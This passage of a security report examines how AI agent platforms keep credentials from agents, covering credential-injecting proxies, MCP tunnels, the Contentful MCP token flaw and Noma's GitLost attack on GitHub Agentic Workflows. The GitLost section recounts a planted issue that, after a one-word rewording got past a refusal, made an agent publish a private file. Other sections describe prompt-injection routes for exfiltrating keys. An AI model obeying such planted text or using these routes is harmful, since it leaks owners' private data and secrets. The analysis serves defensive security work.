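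The model and the harness stay with Anthropic. The customer runs a program called a worker, which collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic, runs the tool calls locally and sends back the results. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* says that tool inputs and outputs go to Anthropic because the model's next step depends on them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that customers' files and repositories don't leave their perimeter, which is true of the stored files but not of the contents that the agent reads. If the agent opens a customer list, for example, the part it reads goes to Anthropic.

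Self-hosting also adds a credential, the environment key, which lets the worker collect sessions and return results. Anthropic's quick-start instructions put it in an environment variable on the customer's machine, where the agent's commands run. Unless the worker hides the variable from those commands, they can read the key, which is the same weakness the first design had. Anthropic tells developers in the same instructions to keep their Anthropic API key off that machine because tool calls could read it.

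A thief with the environment key could collect other sessions from the same queue and return false results to the model. Anthropic's *Security model* tells customers to store the key in a secrets manager and to consider a separate workspace and environment for each group of users who shouldn't be able to affect one another. Revoking a leaked key takes effect on the worker's next call, but Anthropic can't know about the leak unless the customer reports it or the thief's activity looks unusual.

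Customers who self-host lose some of the protection that Anthropic's own sandboxes provide. They can't attach a repository to a session in the usual way, so they need their own method of giving Git a credential without exposing it to the agent's code. They also have to run their own proxy if they want placeholders for API keys, or choose a provider such as Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials at the edge of the network. They are also responsible for restricting which addresses the sandbox can reach. In exchange, they can inspect and control all traffic leaving the sandbox and use their existing monitoring tools.

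### MCP tunnels

The other feature, MCP tunnels, lets Anthropic's proxy reach an MCP server inside a company's private network. A tunnel works with either kind of sandbox. The feature is still a research preview, and Anthropic does not promise to keep it running.

The customer installs two programs. One, from the network company Cloudflare, opens a connection from the private network to Cloudflare's servers. The other, a routing proxy from Anthropic, decrypts each request that comes back over this connection, checks that the address of the intended MCP server is in a permitted range, and passes the request to that server.

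Anthropic describes the connection as "outbound-only". The company's firewall doesn't have to accept any connections from outside, but requests still travel inward once the tunnel is open, as Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains. If the company has connected an agent in Anthropic's cloud to a tool in front of an internal database, the agent can call that tool even after reading a stranger's email. Without the tunnel, the firewall would have blocked that call.

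The requests are encrypted, and only the customer has the private key for the routing proxy's certificate, so Cloudflare can see when data moves and how much, but can't read it. The customer has to guard this key and the tunnel token, which authenticates the connection to Cloudflare. Someone who stole both could probably pose as the routing proxy and read the requests, including any access tokens that Anthropic's side attached for the MCP servers.

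The tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP server. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* makes the customer responsible for setting up OAuth on each server, and Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends requiring OAuth on every server, partly because it allows different permissions for different users. This matters even for an old internal server that never needed a login because only employees could reach it. With a tunnel, agents can reach it too, and without a login the server can't reliably tell which person an agent is working for.

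Even when a company uses both features, Anthropic keeps the conversation, including every tool result. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says that the service stores this history and doesn't qualify for the agreement that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires for handling patient records. A hospital therefore couldn't use it for those records, even with its passwords in the vault. Anthropic now also offers a version that lets the customer run the whole service, including the harness, on its own infrastructure. This version can qualify for zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data, but Anthropic still lists Managed Agents as ineligible for HIPAA, with no exception for this version.

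## Corvic's vault: adding the credential after the request leaves the code

Corvic AI, which runs agents' code in a sandbox, stores its customers' keys in a vault and adds them to requests after they leave the sandbox. Anthropic's placeholders for API keys work similarly, and at least half a dozen other companies now offer proxies of this kind. When Corvic's researchers tested the vault in September 2026, code in the sandbox could not find the key, and unrelated websites did not receive it. But the code could still use the key at the service it belonged to, and so could anyone who controlled the code.

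### How the real key replaces the placeholder

Docker Sandboxes, from the software company Docker, runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine on the developer's computer and a proxy on the same computer, outside the virtual machine. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how the developer stores keys for the proxy to use, and its architecture guide follows one request from start to finish. Suppose the developer has stored a GitHub token, and the agent wants to list a project's open bug reports.

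1. The agent's code writes an ordinary request to GitHub. In the authorization header, the labeled line where a token normally goes, it puts a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy compares the destination with the developer's network rules and stops the request if no rule permits it.
4. The proxy finds that the destination matches the stored GitHub token and fetches the token from the computer's password store.
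5. The proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
6. GitHub's response comes back through the proxy to the agent.

A proxy can also add a token to a request that has no placeholder, as Corvic's does. Placeholders are mainly useful for programs that won't start without a key. Some programs also check that the key begins with the right characters, so Varlock, a tool for managing secrets, can generate placeholders that look like real keys.

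For less common services, Docker gives each secret its own random placeholder, and the proxy searches requests for it. Where the proxy looks matters a lot. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* gives the example of an agent that sends email through a mail service. An attacker plants text telling the agent to write the placeholder into the body of an email. If the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, the email will contain the real key, and the mail service will deliver it to the attacker. Checking the destination wouldn't prevent this, because the request goes to the right service.

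Docker's proxy once worked this way, replacing a placeholder that appeared "anywhere in the request", according to an earlier version of Docker's documentation. The proxy now replaces it only in headers that the developer has named or that Docker lists by default. Novita AI, which rents out sandboxes, also limits replacement to headers. Varlock goes further and skips headers that services often log or pass on. It also blocks a request if two copies of the placeholder appear where it would replace them, because it has no way to determine which copy is legitimate.

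### Encrypted traffic

Most web services use HTTPS, which encrypts a request so that nothing between the program and the service can read or change it, including a proxy that needs to add a header. *Agent Vault*, from Infisical, a company that sells software for managing secrets, describes the usual workaround. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs accept the proxy as the real service. The program encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts it, removes any credential the code supplied and adds the right one. The proxy then checks the real service's certificate and encrypts the request again for that service.

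The proxy can therefore read everything the agent exchanges with these services, including customer data. The private key behind the certificate also needs protection, since someone who stole it could pose as any website to programs in the sandbox. Some programs accept only one particular certificate for a service, and the documentation for devsandbox, another sandbox tool, warns that such programs won't work behind its proxy.

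Developers usually direct programs to the proxy with an environment variable, but an agent can unset it. Infisical therefore tells customers to block every other route out of the sandbox. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation to network traffic. If a request uses unencrypted HTTP, Docker's proxy forwards it without adding the key, because others on the route could read the key.

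A proxy that handles every key has to be very reliable. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) describes how TRM Labs extended Infisical's proxy to read keys from a different vault. Bhinder had an AI agent write the code, then had other agents review it on the assumption that it was wrong. They found that the code never checked the token it used to log in to the vault, so a bad token would have failed silently later. Bhinder warns that a bug in such a proxy could leak the key, send the wrong one or let requests through when it should block them. E2B, another sandbox provider, guards against one of these failures by removing the header when its proxy can't find the secret. The request may then fail, but it won't carry a credential supplied by the sandbox code.

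### Signed requests, databases and SSH

Some services, such as Amazon's cloud service AWS, never receive the key. The program uses the key to sign the request, and the service checks the signature. If the program has only a placeholder, the signature is invalid, and the request contains no placeholder for the proxy to replace with the real key.

The proxy has to sign the request itself. NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* describes a proxy that removes the worthless signature and computes a new one with the real key. When the signature must cover the request body, the proxy has to hold the whole body in memory, up to a limit of 10 MiB. The proxy can't reproduce the signatures of programs that sign a large upload piece by piece.

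According to Varlock, signing is safer than replacing a placeholder, and this seems right. When a proxy replaces a placeholder, the real key travels to the service, which might log it or send it back. With AWS, the key stays in the proxy, and the service receives a signature for that one request instead.

The shop's database password is harder to keep out of the sandbox, because programs usually connect to databases with the database's own protocol rather than over the web. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, only the proxy for web traffic adds credentials. Docker forwards other connections if the network rules permit them, but a script that connects directly to a database still needs the real password inside the sandbox. Many developers probably have this problem, since GitGuardian found database connection strings in MCP configuration files. They could put a small web service or an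 MCP server in front of the database and give the password to that instead.

For SSH, Docker lets programs in the sandbox contact a helper program on the developer's computer that holds the private keys and signs login requests. Programs in the sandbox cannot copy a key, but any of them can request a signature, so a malicious script could log in to any server that accepts the developer's key, as long as the network rules allow the connection.

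The proxy can also fail to protect a key if there are copies elsewhere. In one Docker mode, the agent works on its own copy of a repository and can't change the original. But it can still read every file in the original folder, including password files that the developer kept out of Git.

Product descriptions don't always make these limits clear. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* says that agents using its OpenShell sandbox never see the real keys. Its explanation supports this for calls to a language model. For other services, it says OpenShell sets environment variables inside the sandbox, but doesn't say whether these contain placeholders or real keys. A customer could print one of the variables to find out.

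### Services that send the key back

A service may repeat the key in its response, for example in an error message that lists the headers it received. The agent would then have the key even though the proxy worked as intended.

Docker's proxy searches responses for secrets that it inserted in place of a random placeholder, and masks them before the agent receives the response. It recognizes the original text and a few common encodings, such as base64. Docker acknowledges that masking can't guarantee secrecy. The proxy doesn't check WebSocket messages, which some services use for live updates, and it would miss a key that the service had split across two fields. Masking can also make a response unreadable to the program.

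An attacker might be able to exploit this even without a faulty service, because some web services have a debugging function that repeats a request back to the sender, and a hijacked agent could call it on purpose. Masking would catch a plain copy of the key but might miss one that the service had altered.

### Corvic's two experiments

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report two experiments on Corvic's vault. They work for Corvic and ran both experiments in their own account on September 27, 2026.

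Corvic stores each connection as a "connector" containing the service's address, the key and the name of the header that carries the key. The agent's code receives only the names of its connectors. In each experiment, the researchers gave code in the sandbox one connector and ran a fixed set of tests whose expected results they had written down in advance.

One experiment used a connector for FRED, a service for economic data. The code searched the names and values of the sandbox's 20 environment variables for a key and found nothing that looked like one. It also checked for 12 files where programs commonly keep credentials, but none of them existed. It then tried two addresses where cloud providers give credentials to programs on their machines, and neither responded within six seconds.

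The other experiment used a connector for GitHub. The code requested its account's identity from GitHub without supplying a token, and GitHub returned it. This positive control showed that the vault had added the token. The code also inspected the request before sending it and found no authorization header, so the vault must have added the token later.

As negative controls, the code in both experiments sent requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, and the responses contained no token. A request to OpenAI also failed for lack of a credential, even while the GitHub connector was active. The experiments needed both kinds of control because a sandbox with no internet connection would pass every test for leaks.

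Kenney and colleagues report that all 16 tests, in seven groups, had the expected result. Five tests checked whether the vault tied the key to the right service, and one checked whether an authorized call worked. The other five groups had two tests each and covered environment variables, files, other websites, the code's view of its own requests, and the cloud providers' addresses.

Kenney and colleagues scored a failure in the FRED experiment separately from the 16 because nothing leaked. They describe it as a configuration error that failed safely. Corvic had set up the connector to put the key in the authorization header, but FRED reads it from a query parameter in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Docker's current placeholders would have the same problem with FRED, since the proxy replaces them only in headers. Varlock lets the developer name a query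 parameter instead.

The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as a test of leaks. No call succeeded, so there is no proof that the vault attached the FRED key to any request. If it didn't, the echo services had no key to return. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its positive control worked, but it sent requests to only two echo services and one unrelated service.

The researchers also searched for keys by their usual opening characters and by suspicious variable names. GitHub tokens have recognizable opening characters, so the search should have found any that were present. It could have missed a key without such characters if the key was stored under an ordinary variable name.

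An article on DZone describes seven similar tests of Docker Sandboxes during real agent work, and the agent's environment contained no key there either. This is some evidence from outside Corvic that this kind of design hides keys from code, but it concerns a different product and doesn't show that Corvic's vault is free of bugs.

### The paths Corvic didn't test

Kenney and colleagues list several ways around the vault that they didn't test. One is a redirect, a response that tells a program to try another address. If the proxy follows a redirect and keeps the header, it sends the key to the new address. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g7g-hmwm-6rv2* (2026), an MCP server for the workflow software n8n had a related flaw because it checked certain addresses before contacting them but then followed redirects from them.

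Another path the experiments didn't test is DNS rebinding. DNS translates a website's name into a numeric address. An attacker who owns a name can point it to a harmless address while a gateway checks it, then to a machine inside the company when the gateway connects. Wiz's *CVE-2026-53708* describes such a flaw in IBM's MCP gateway, ContextForge. IBM fixed it in version 1.0.3. IBM later reported another rebinding flaw, in how the gateway calls tools, and fixed it in version 1.0.7. If Corvic's proxy checks the service's certificate before sending a key, as Infisical's does, rebinding alone probably wouldn't expose the key.

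The researchers also didn't test what happens when an access token expires and the vault has to get a new one. Docker keeps the new token out of the sandbox by default, but a setting called "passthrough" lets the real token in.

Most importantly, the experiments were fixed tests in which nobody tried to hijack an agent. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault. Such a test would probably show that hijacked agents misuse the key without seeing it, since the successful GitHub call already shows that code in the sandbox can act as the account's owner.

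### The threat scores

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 25. The last column below compares these scores with what the experiments tested.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 | Nothing |
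| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 | Nothing |
| A key goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 | Echo services and unrelated services |
| Code finds a key in the sandbox | 20 | 4 | Variables, files and cloud addresses |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 | Nothing |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 | Nothing |
| Logs or error messages leak a key | 16 | 8 | Nothing directly |
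| Someone sets up a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 | One accidental case, with FRED |

The scores are the researchers' opinions, which the paper describes as expert judgments for setting priorities. Nobody counted how often secrets leaked with and without the vault. The arithmetic also makes the scores look more precise than they are. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the likelihood or damage of a rating of 2, so a fall in the score from 25 to 4 doesn't mean that the vault removes 84% of the risk.

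The 4 for pasted secrets also depends on what users do. A vault gives people a better place to put a key, but it can't stop them from pasting one into a chat. Kenney and colleagues separately recommend software that detects and blocks pasted keys. Without that software, or without users who know not to paste keys, the score should be higher.

The score for connectors with too many permissions drops only slightly, from 20 to 15, which is more convincing because Corvic's vault, like Anthropic's, can't reduce a token's permissions. It isn't clear why the score falls at all. Perhaps the researchers gave some credit because nobody can take the token and use it elsewhere.

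The paper names this threat and prompt injection as the two that improve least, but by its own numbers, wrongly configured connectors improve by only 3 points, while prompt injection improves by 13. A 13-point improvement seems generous for an attack that works by changing what the agent does.

### The Contentful flaw: a key sent to the wrong address

Corvic's proxy attaches a key only to requests sent to the service the key belongs to. This is called origin binding, and without it an attacker can get a key that the agent has never seen.

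Contentful, whose software stores text and images for websites, publishes an MCP server that lets agents edit this content. The server holds a token for the customer's account and adds it to requests, so the agent doesn't need it. *CVE-2026-53957* (Hatagale, August 2026) describes a serious flaw in two of the server's tools, which export and import a customer's content. Both tools accepted a network address as an optional argument. If the model supplied one, the server sent its requests to that address and attached the token as usual.

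An attacker could exploit this by planting text in any Contentful entry the agent would read. The text would tell the agent to run an export using the attacker's address, and the server would send the token there. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) also describes the token going to an endpoint the attacker controls. The two tools were off by default, but the agent could turn them on with another tool call.

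The server's other tools were safe because they ignored any address the model supplied and always used the one in the server's settings. Contentful fixed the flaw in version 1.7.19 by removing the address arguments before the export and import tools could use them.

Similar flaws have appeared elsewhere. In *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access*, Pluto Security, a company that studies MCP servers, describes one it found in a popular server for GitLab, a service that hosts code. An optional feature let each request name the GitLab site to contact. The server checked that the address was well formed but not that the site was trusted, and it attached its token either way. The developers fixed this in June 2026 with a list of permitted sites. *CVE-2026-81101* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a program that checked the address when it came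 from an environment variable but not when a user typed it in.

Both Contentful's server and the program in INCIBE's notice had a proper check, but the developers had left it out of one route in each. A proxy that all requests pass through is safer because it needs the check in only one place. In Deno's sandbox, for example, the developer lists the permitted hosts for each secret. When a third-party add-on requests a credential, Docker asks the developer to approve the addresses that may receive it, since a malicious add-on could otherwise name its own server.

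But a proxy around the sandbox doesn't protect keys that other programs hold. According to Docker's security guide, MCP servers that a developer runs locally with Docker Sandboxes operate outside the virtual machine. If one of them had Contentful's flaw, it would send its own token from the developer's computer, and that request would not pass through the sandbox's proxy.

Origin binding also doesn't restrict what the agent does at the right service. Another flaw in the MCP server for n8n allowed a specially written workflow ID to send a request to a different function on the same site. The server attached its n8n key, and the request could reach functions that the operator had disabled. Docker warns that its default network rules permit all addresses ending in googleapis.com, which cover Google's AI models and many of its other services.

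A company can narrow this by checking more of the request. Varlock's rules can let an agent use a payment service but block refunds, and Cloudflare shows how to allow only requests that read data. Such rules need care because one web address can be written in many ways. Varlock converts each address to a standard form before it applies the rules, and rejects addresses it can't interpret with certainty. By default, though, it lets requests that match no rule pass without a key, so an agent could still send data to an unlisted site unless the developer turns on strict mode.

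### CapSeal: permission for one kind of action

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose a design in which the agent must ask for permission to do one narrow kind of action and never has general use of a key. A trusted program called a broker runs on the same machine, holds the keys and carries out the permitted actions.

Suppose an agent needs to send text to a language model at another company. It asks the broker for permission, giving the key's name, the service's address, the exact path, the method and the expected content format. The broker checks this request against the company's policy, which can permit it, refuse it or require further approval. If the policy permits it, the broker returns a handle, which is a reference to that permission. The agent then submits the content with the handle. The broker checks that the request stays within the permission, adds the key and sends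 the request to the service.

The handle works much like Hardy's tickets. Stealing a handle should be far less useful than stealing a key, because a handle is valid only for a limited time and number of uses, and only in the session that received it. Each use also carries a fresh number and a timestamp, so someone who recorded an earlier request couldn't send it again.

For SSH, the broker runs the command itself. The permission names the server, the user and the beginning of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the amount of output. The broker also checks the server's identity against a stored fingerprint before running the command. This is stricter than Docker's arrangement, in which any program in the sandbox can request a signature, but tools that expect the usual SSH helper need changes.

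The CapSeal paper reports some results, though its abstract, from April 2026, mentions only a plan for evaluating the system. Jin and colleagues ran scripted scenarios against CapSeal and two baseline systems that gave the agent the key directly. When prompted for the key to a web service, both baselines revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. None of the three systems revealed an SSH key.

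These results support hiding the key, which simpler proxies also do, but they don't show that narrow permissions help. When prompts asked the agents to use a key at the wrong address or run a forbidden command, every attempt failed, even against the baselines without CapSeal's restrictions. The attacks were probably too weak, or something else in the test setup blocked them. A useful test would need an attack that succeeds against a baseline and fails against CapSeal. No independent evaluation seems to have appeared since.

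CapSeal seems to add little delay. In Jin and colleagues' tests on local servers, without a live language model, it added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. An agent usually waits far longer than that for the model to respond.

Writing the policy is the harder part. In CapSeal the agent proposes the scope of its own permission, so a hijacked agent can ask for as much as the policy allows, and a loose policy gives little protection. Even a strict policy on the format of requests wouldn't stop the shop's customers from looking up one another's orders, because those requests have the same format as legitimate ones.

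## GitHub Agentic Workflows: private files leaked without a stolen secret

GitHub hosts code for companies and open-source projects. Its Agentic Workflows service runs an AI agent in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report. GitHub designed the service so that the agent never has a credential. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security got one of these agents to publish a file from a private repository. The agent requested the file through GitHub's own gateway, without a stolen token, and posted the contents in a public comment.

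### Which container holds what

A developer writes a text file with a short block of settings, followed by a description of the task in ordinary language. A compiler turns the file into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system. When the service entered public preview in June 2026, GitHub (2026) suggested using it to sort issues (the bug reports and requests that people post on a project), analyze failed tests and update documentation.

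In an ordinary Actions job, every program can read the job's keys, and the build-system attacks earlier in 2026 exploited this. GitHub's March 2026 post *Under the hood* describes a layout that puts the agent in one container and the keys in others, all on the same virtual machine.

| Container | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Runs the agent and its commands | None, by design |
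| Firewall | Lets web requests through to permitted domains only | None that GitHub mentions |
| API proxy | Forwards requests to the model's provider | The key for the model |
| MCP gateway | Starts the MCP servers, and checks and logs tool calls | The credentials for the tools |
| GitHub MCP server | Reads issues, code and pull requests (proposed code changes) | A GitHub token |

When the agent reads an issue, its request goes through the firewall to the gateway, which passes it to the GitHub MCP server. That server sends the request to GitHub with the token, and the response comes back the same way.

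Coding agents need compilers and other programs, and GitHub didn't want to install everything twice, so it lets the agent see the virtual machine's own files, mostly read-only. It covers selected folders with empty ones, but this hides a key only if the key is in one of those folders. Environment variables need similar care. GitHub's *v0.82.12*, the release notes for a version from July 17, 2026, lists a fix for a bug that let some credentials from a job's outputs into the agent's sandbox, so a few workflows may have had secrets there after all.

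GitHub's *Security Architecture* also warns developers not to rely on the API proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. Any script that runs there can probably incur charges on the model key.

### How the agent's writes are handled

GitHub expected that attackers would hijack some agents, and that a hijacked agent could do harm without a secret, for example by flooding a project with pointless issues. So the agent can read from GitHub while it runs but can't write to it.

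1. To post a comment or propose a code change, the agent calls a separate MCP server named safe outputs, which only saves the proposal.
2. The agent finishes and exits.
3. A fixed set of filters goes through the saved proposals. They drop any kind of write that the developer didn't permit and enforce a cap on the number, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove web addresses and secrets from the text.
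4. A second AI agent, in a separate job, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy, and can block everything.
5. Another job carries out what is left. It has only the permission it needs, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

This design protects the repository well. The agent never runs alongside a token that can write, and even a completely hijacked agent can't open a fourth pull request if the cap is three.

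It is weaker at protecting what the agent has read. The step that removes secrets from saved files searches for the exact values of the secrets that the workflow uses, so it doesn't remove private source code, which isn't a secret in this sense. The second agent could in principle detect private code, but GitHub gives it only the saved proposals, the code changes and the original instructions. It can't look at the repositories themselves, so it may not be able to identify which are private.

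Developers can also set this second check to warn instead of block. In July, one of GitHub's own workflows created a pull request with a notice saying that the check had "failed to produce results" and that a person must review the output.

### GitLost

On July 6, 2026, Noma disclosed an attack it named GitLost. MCP Directory's *GitLost* reprints the settings of the workflow Noma tested, and they look cautious. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It declared permission to read its own repository and could write only a comment. The token in the GitHub MCP server was read-only.

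Noma's researchers posted an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine message from a sales executive. It asked, among other things, for the contents of a file in a private repository under the same account. The agent fetched the file and included it in its reply, which GitHub posted where anyone could read it. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the reply contained the READMEs (introductory files) from one private and one public repository.

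The private README was a line or two of test text, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma owned all the repositories, so no real company lost anything. But an attacker could have requested a source code file in the same way.

Most of the defenses let the comment through. The developer had permitted comments, and the attack needed only one. The README contained no secret for the filters to remove. GitHub also cleans up the text of incoming issues by disabling HTML tags and removing links to unlisted sites, but the request was in plain English and contained neither.

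Expert Insights reports that the model refused the original request but complied when the researchers added one linking word that made the request look like part of the existing task. MCP Directory instead says the added word got past the second AI agent. Noma's explanation, that the word caused the model "to reframe its output rather than refuse it", fits the first account better. Either way, the second agent didn't block the comment.

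The gateway can hide content from the agent based on who wrote it. This filter should have stopped an outsider's issue, and it is unclear why it didn't. In March, GitHub made the filter automatic and gave public repositories a stricter setting, which admits only text from owners, members and collaborators (*Weekly Update*, 2026). Later that week, GitHub ended an exemption for workflows that log in as a GitHub App, a kind of account for software. MCP Directory lists the filter among the defenses that were running but doesn't explain how the issue got past it.

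Noma's researchers may have posted the issue from an account the repository trusted. Or the filter may not have applied, since it works on tool-call results, and an issue's text can also enter the prompt directly from the event that starts the workflow. If the first explanation is right, the test didn't show that an outsider could carry out the attack. An outsider would also need somebody to assign the issue. MCP Directory says Noma's researchers assigned it themselves, while SiliconANGLE says GitHub's automation did. On a real project, the assignment would have to come from a maintainer or a rule that assigns new issues automatically.

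### Why hiding the token didn't help

The attack needed an agent that read text from an untrusted person, could read private files, and could publish its answer. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The attacker had little reason to steal the token, because the agent was already using it on the attacker's behalf.

GitHub's containers mainly keep the token secret. They don't limit whose requests the agent can use it for or how many repositories it gives access to. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it read a private repository for an outsider who had opened an issue but had no right to read that repository.

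A leak like this is also harder to notice and undo than a theft. A stolen token may be used from an unfamiliar address, but here the logs show a valid token being used from its usual place for a call that the settings permit. MCP Directory recommends an alert whenever a job reads a repository other than the one that triggered it, which would catch this case. Revoking the token would prevent the next leak, but the comment would already be public, and people may have copied it.

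Willison described the same pattern in May 2025, in an attack on people who had connected GitHub's MCP server to an assistant such as Claude. The attacker planted instructions in a public issue. Once the user asked the assistant to look at the project's issues, it opened a public pull request that listed the user's private repositories by name. Willison had worried that people would combine several MCP servers that together allowed such a leak, but he found that GitHub's server made one possible on its own. That attack required a person to start the task, while Agentic Workflows can run with nobody present.

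### A product flaw or a misconfigured workflow

Most of the press treated GitLost as a flaw in GitHub's product. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* relayed Noma's warning that attackers without a login could leak private data. Several developers disagreed in comments under Noma's published test. They argued that Noma had caused the leak itself by creating a token with access to private repositories and giving it to an agent that answers the public.

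GitHub's documentation supports the developers on the main fact. By default, the agent can access only the current repository and public ones, and the developer has to add another credential before it can read other private repositories. Noma's workflow only declared permission for its own repository, so the wider access must have come from a token that the researchers added. One critic quoted by MCP Directory also pointed to GitHub's advice to "Scope repository access to the minimum set of repositories needed". Noma had to ignore that advice to demonstrate what happens when people don't follow it.

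Judging by the same documentation, however, the mistake looks easy to make. Developers have legitimate reasons to add a wider token, for instance if an agent needs to check how a change affects a related project. GitHub's instructions for creating one offer a choice between "All repositories" and specific ones. If the developer saves the token under a certain reserved name, every workflow with access to it uses it, even though the token isn't named in the workflow file. A colleague reviewing that file would therefore find only the modest permissions that Noma's file had. Another setting limits which repositories the agent may read, whatever the token allows, but it defaults to "all".

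GitHub had also set itself a higher standard. In its March post, it assumed that a hijacked agent would "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions", and posting private text in a permitted comment is an obvious way to do that. In the same post, GitHub promised further controls "in the coming months" that would distinguish public from private repositories, so it evidently knew that something was missing.

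So Noma's setup was a misconfiguration, and the product did very little to contain it. "Critical" seems too strong for an attack that depends on an optional token, unless many companies have added one. Nobody seems to have counted how many have. MCP Directory plausibly guesses that some have, and probably more than most security teams have checked.

### Which link each control would cut

Several controls could have broken the chain between the issue and the comment, at different points and at different costs.

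| Control | What happens to the request for the private file | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden token, as in Noma's test | The agent gets the file and publishes it | The leak succeeds |
| A token for one repository | GitHub refuses to return the file | The agent can't do useful work across private repositories |
| A gateway limited to the current repository | The gateway refuses, although the token would permit it | The token is still broad if a request reaches GitHub another way |
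| A rule on data flow | The agent gets the file but then can't post in public | The rule also blocks harmless comments |
| A person who approves each comment | The agent gets the file and drafts the comment | The person has to notice that the text is private |

The one-repository token is the most dependable of these because GitHub itself enforces it, and nothing on the virtual machine can get around it. It directly applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. For a workflow that only answers questions about one project, the only drawback is the effort of making several tokens instead of one. A company could also require human approval for public comments, as it might for actions on regulated records, but would lose some of the convenience it installed the agent for.

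Noma recommends separating what users write from the agent's instructions, but this is hard. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a commenter who compares the problem to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers fixed that by keeping the input separate from the command. An agent that answers issues can't do the same, because the issue is the request it is supposed to act on.

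The rule on data flow is the only control in the table that lets the agent read private files and still stops it from publishing them automatically. GitHub's gateway had a version of it months before GitLost. When the agent reads from a private repository, the gateway gives the agent a label with that repository's name. Each server that can write has a list of labels it accepts, and the gateway rejects a write from an agent whose label isn't on the list. The label has to apply to the agent as a whole, because no program can reliably tell which of the model's words came from which file. As a result, once the agent has read one private file, it can't post anything in public, even a message that contains nothing private.

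This rule had no effect in Noma's test. GitHub's compiler wrote the list of accepted labels automatically and, according to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation, derived it from the repositories that the agent could read. If the developer had named certain repositories, the list contained their labels. If the setting was "all", the default, the list was a single asterisk that accepted everything. Noma's compiled workflow contains that asterisk.

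Naming the repositories probably wouldn't have made the labels much more useful. If a developer had listed one private and one public repository, the compiler would have put both on the list of accepted labels, and the agent could still have carried text from one to the other. A developer who named only the public repository would have been safe, but only because the gateway would have refused to fetch the private file. GitHub's spring documentation for the gateway describes the same scheme. It tracks where data came from, but a list derived this way doesn't account for who can read the place where the data is going.

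### What GitHub changed in July 2026

Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing, and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub hadn't added the note or answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. It also reported Noma's view that no code change could fix the flaw. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says that GitHub later updated its documentation, but that Noma still considers the design flawed.

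But GitHub had changed its software more than its public statements indicated. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* describes a new default that was in place by July 12, six days after the disclosure. If the workflow's own repository is public, the gateway limits the agent to public repositories, even if the token opens private ones. This default would have blocked Noma's agent from reading the private README. A related check tests whether the agent is writing to a public place, which the older labels did not cover.

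In the online discussion of GitLost, one developer proposed that an agent should have no permissions that the person talking to it lacks. The new default comes close to this principle. Anyone can read a public repository, so an outsider gains nothing by asking the agent to read one.

A developer who wants private data to flow into public places now has to allow it in the workflow's settings. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the code change that added this option, provides two ways to do this. The first turns the protections off completely, but the compiler rejects it in strict mode, which GitHub's March post described as the default. The second exempts only the servers the developer names from the check on where the agent writes.

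Version 0.82.9, released on July 13, added the option and closed a second route to the same data. Agents can also reach GitHub through its command-line program, which has its own proxy. That proxy's default policy had ignored whether the workflow's repository was public, so a workflow using it could still have read private repositories after the gateway stopped allowing this. The Contentful flaw had much the same cause.

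It isn't clear that GitLost prompted these changes. The controls resemble the ones GitHub had promised in March, the gateway's specification defined them before the July 12 code change, and the release highlights don't mention Noma. Reports that GitLost has no code fix are now out of date for the attack that Noma demonstrated. Noma is right that GitHub can't stop a model from following planted text, but by default GitHub now keeps private files away from a model that reads such text.

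Companies that adopted the service early should check which version they have. A compiled workflow can specify the exact version of a container it runs, as Noma's did for the GitHub MCP server, so workflows from the spring may keep the old behavior until someone recompiles them.

The new default also applies only to workflows in public repositories. In private ones, GitHub's March default let the agent read text from any author, and the list of readable repositories still defaults to every repository the token can access. Suppose a company lets a contractor open issues in one private repository, where the agent has a token for all the company's private repositories. The contractor could ask for a file from the payroll repository, and the agent might post it in a reply. Nothing would become public, so a check for public destinations wouldn't catch the leak. To prevent it, the company would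 have to narrow the token's access or restrict the agent to the current repository, which takes one line in the settings.

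## The Mittwald breach: tokens stolen from a server for AI assistants

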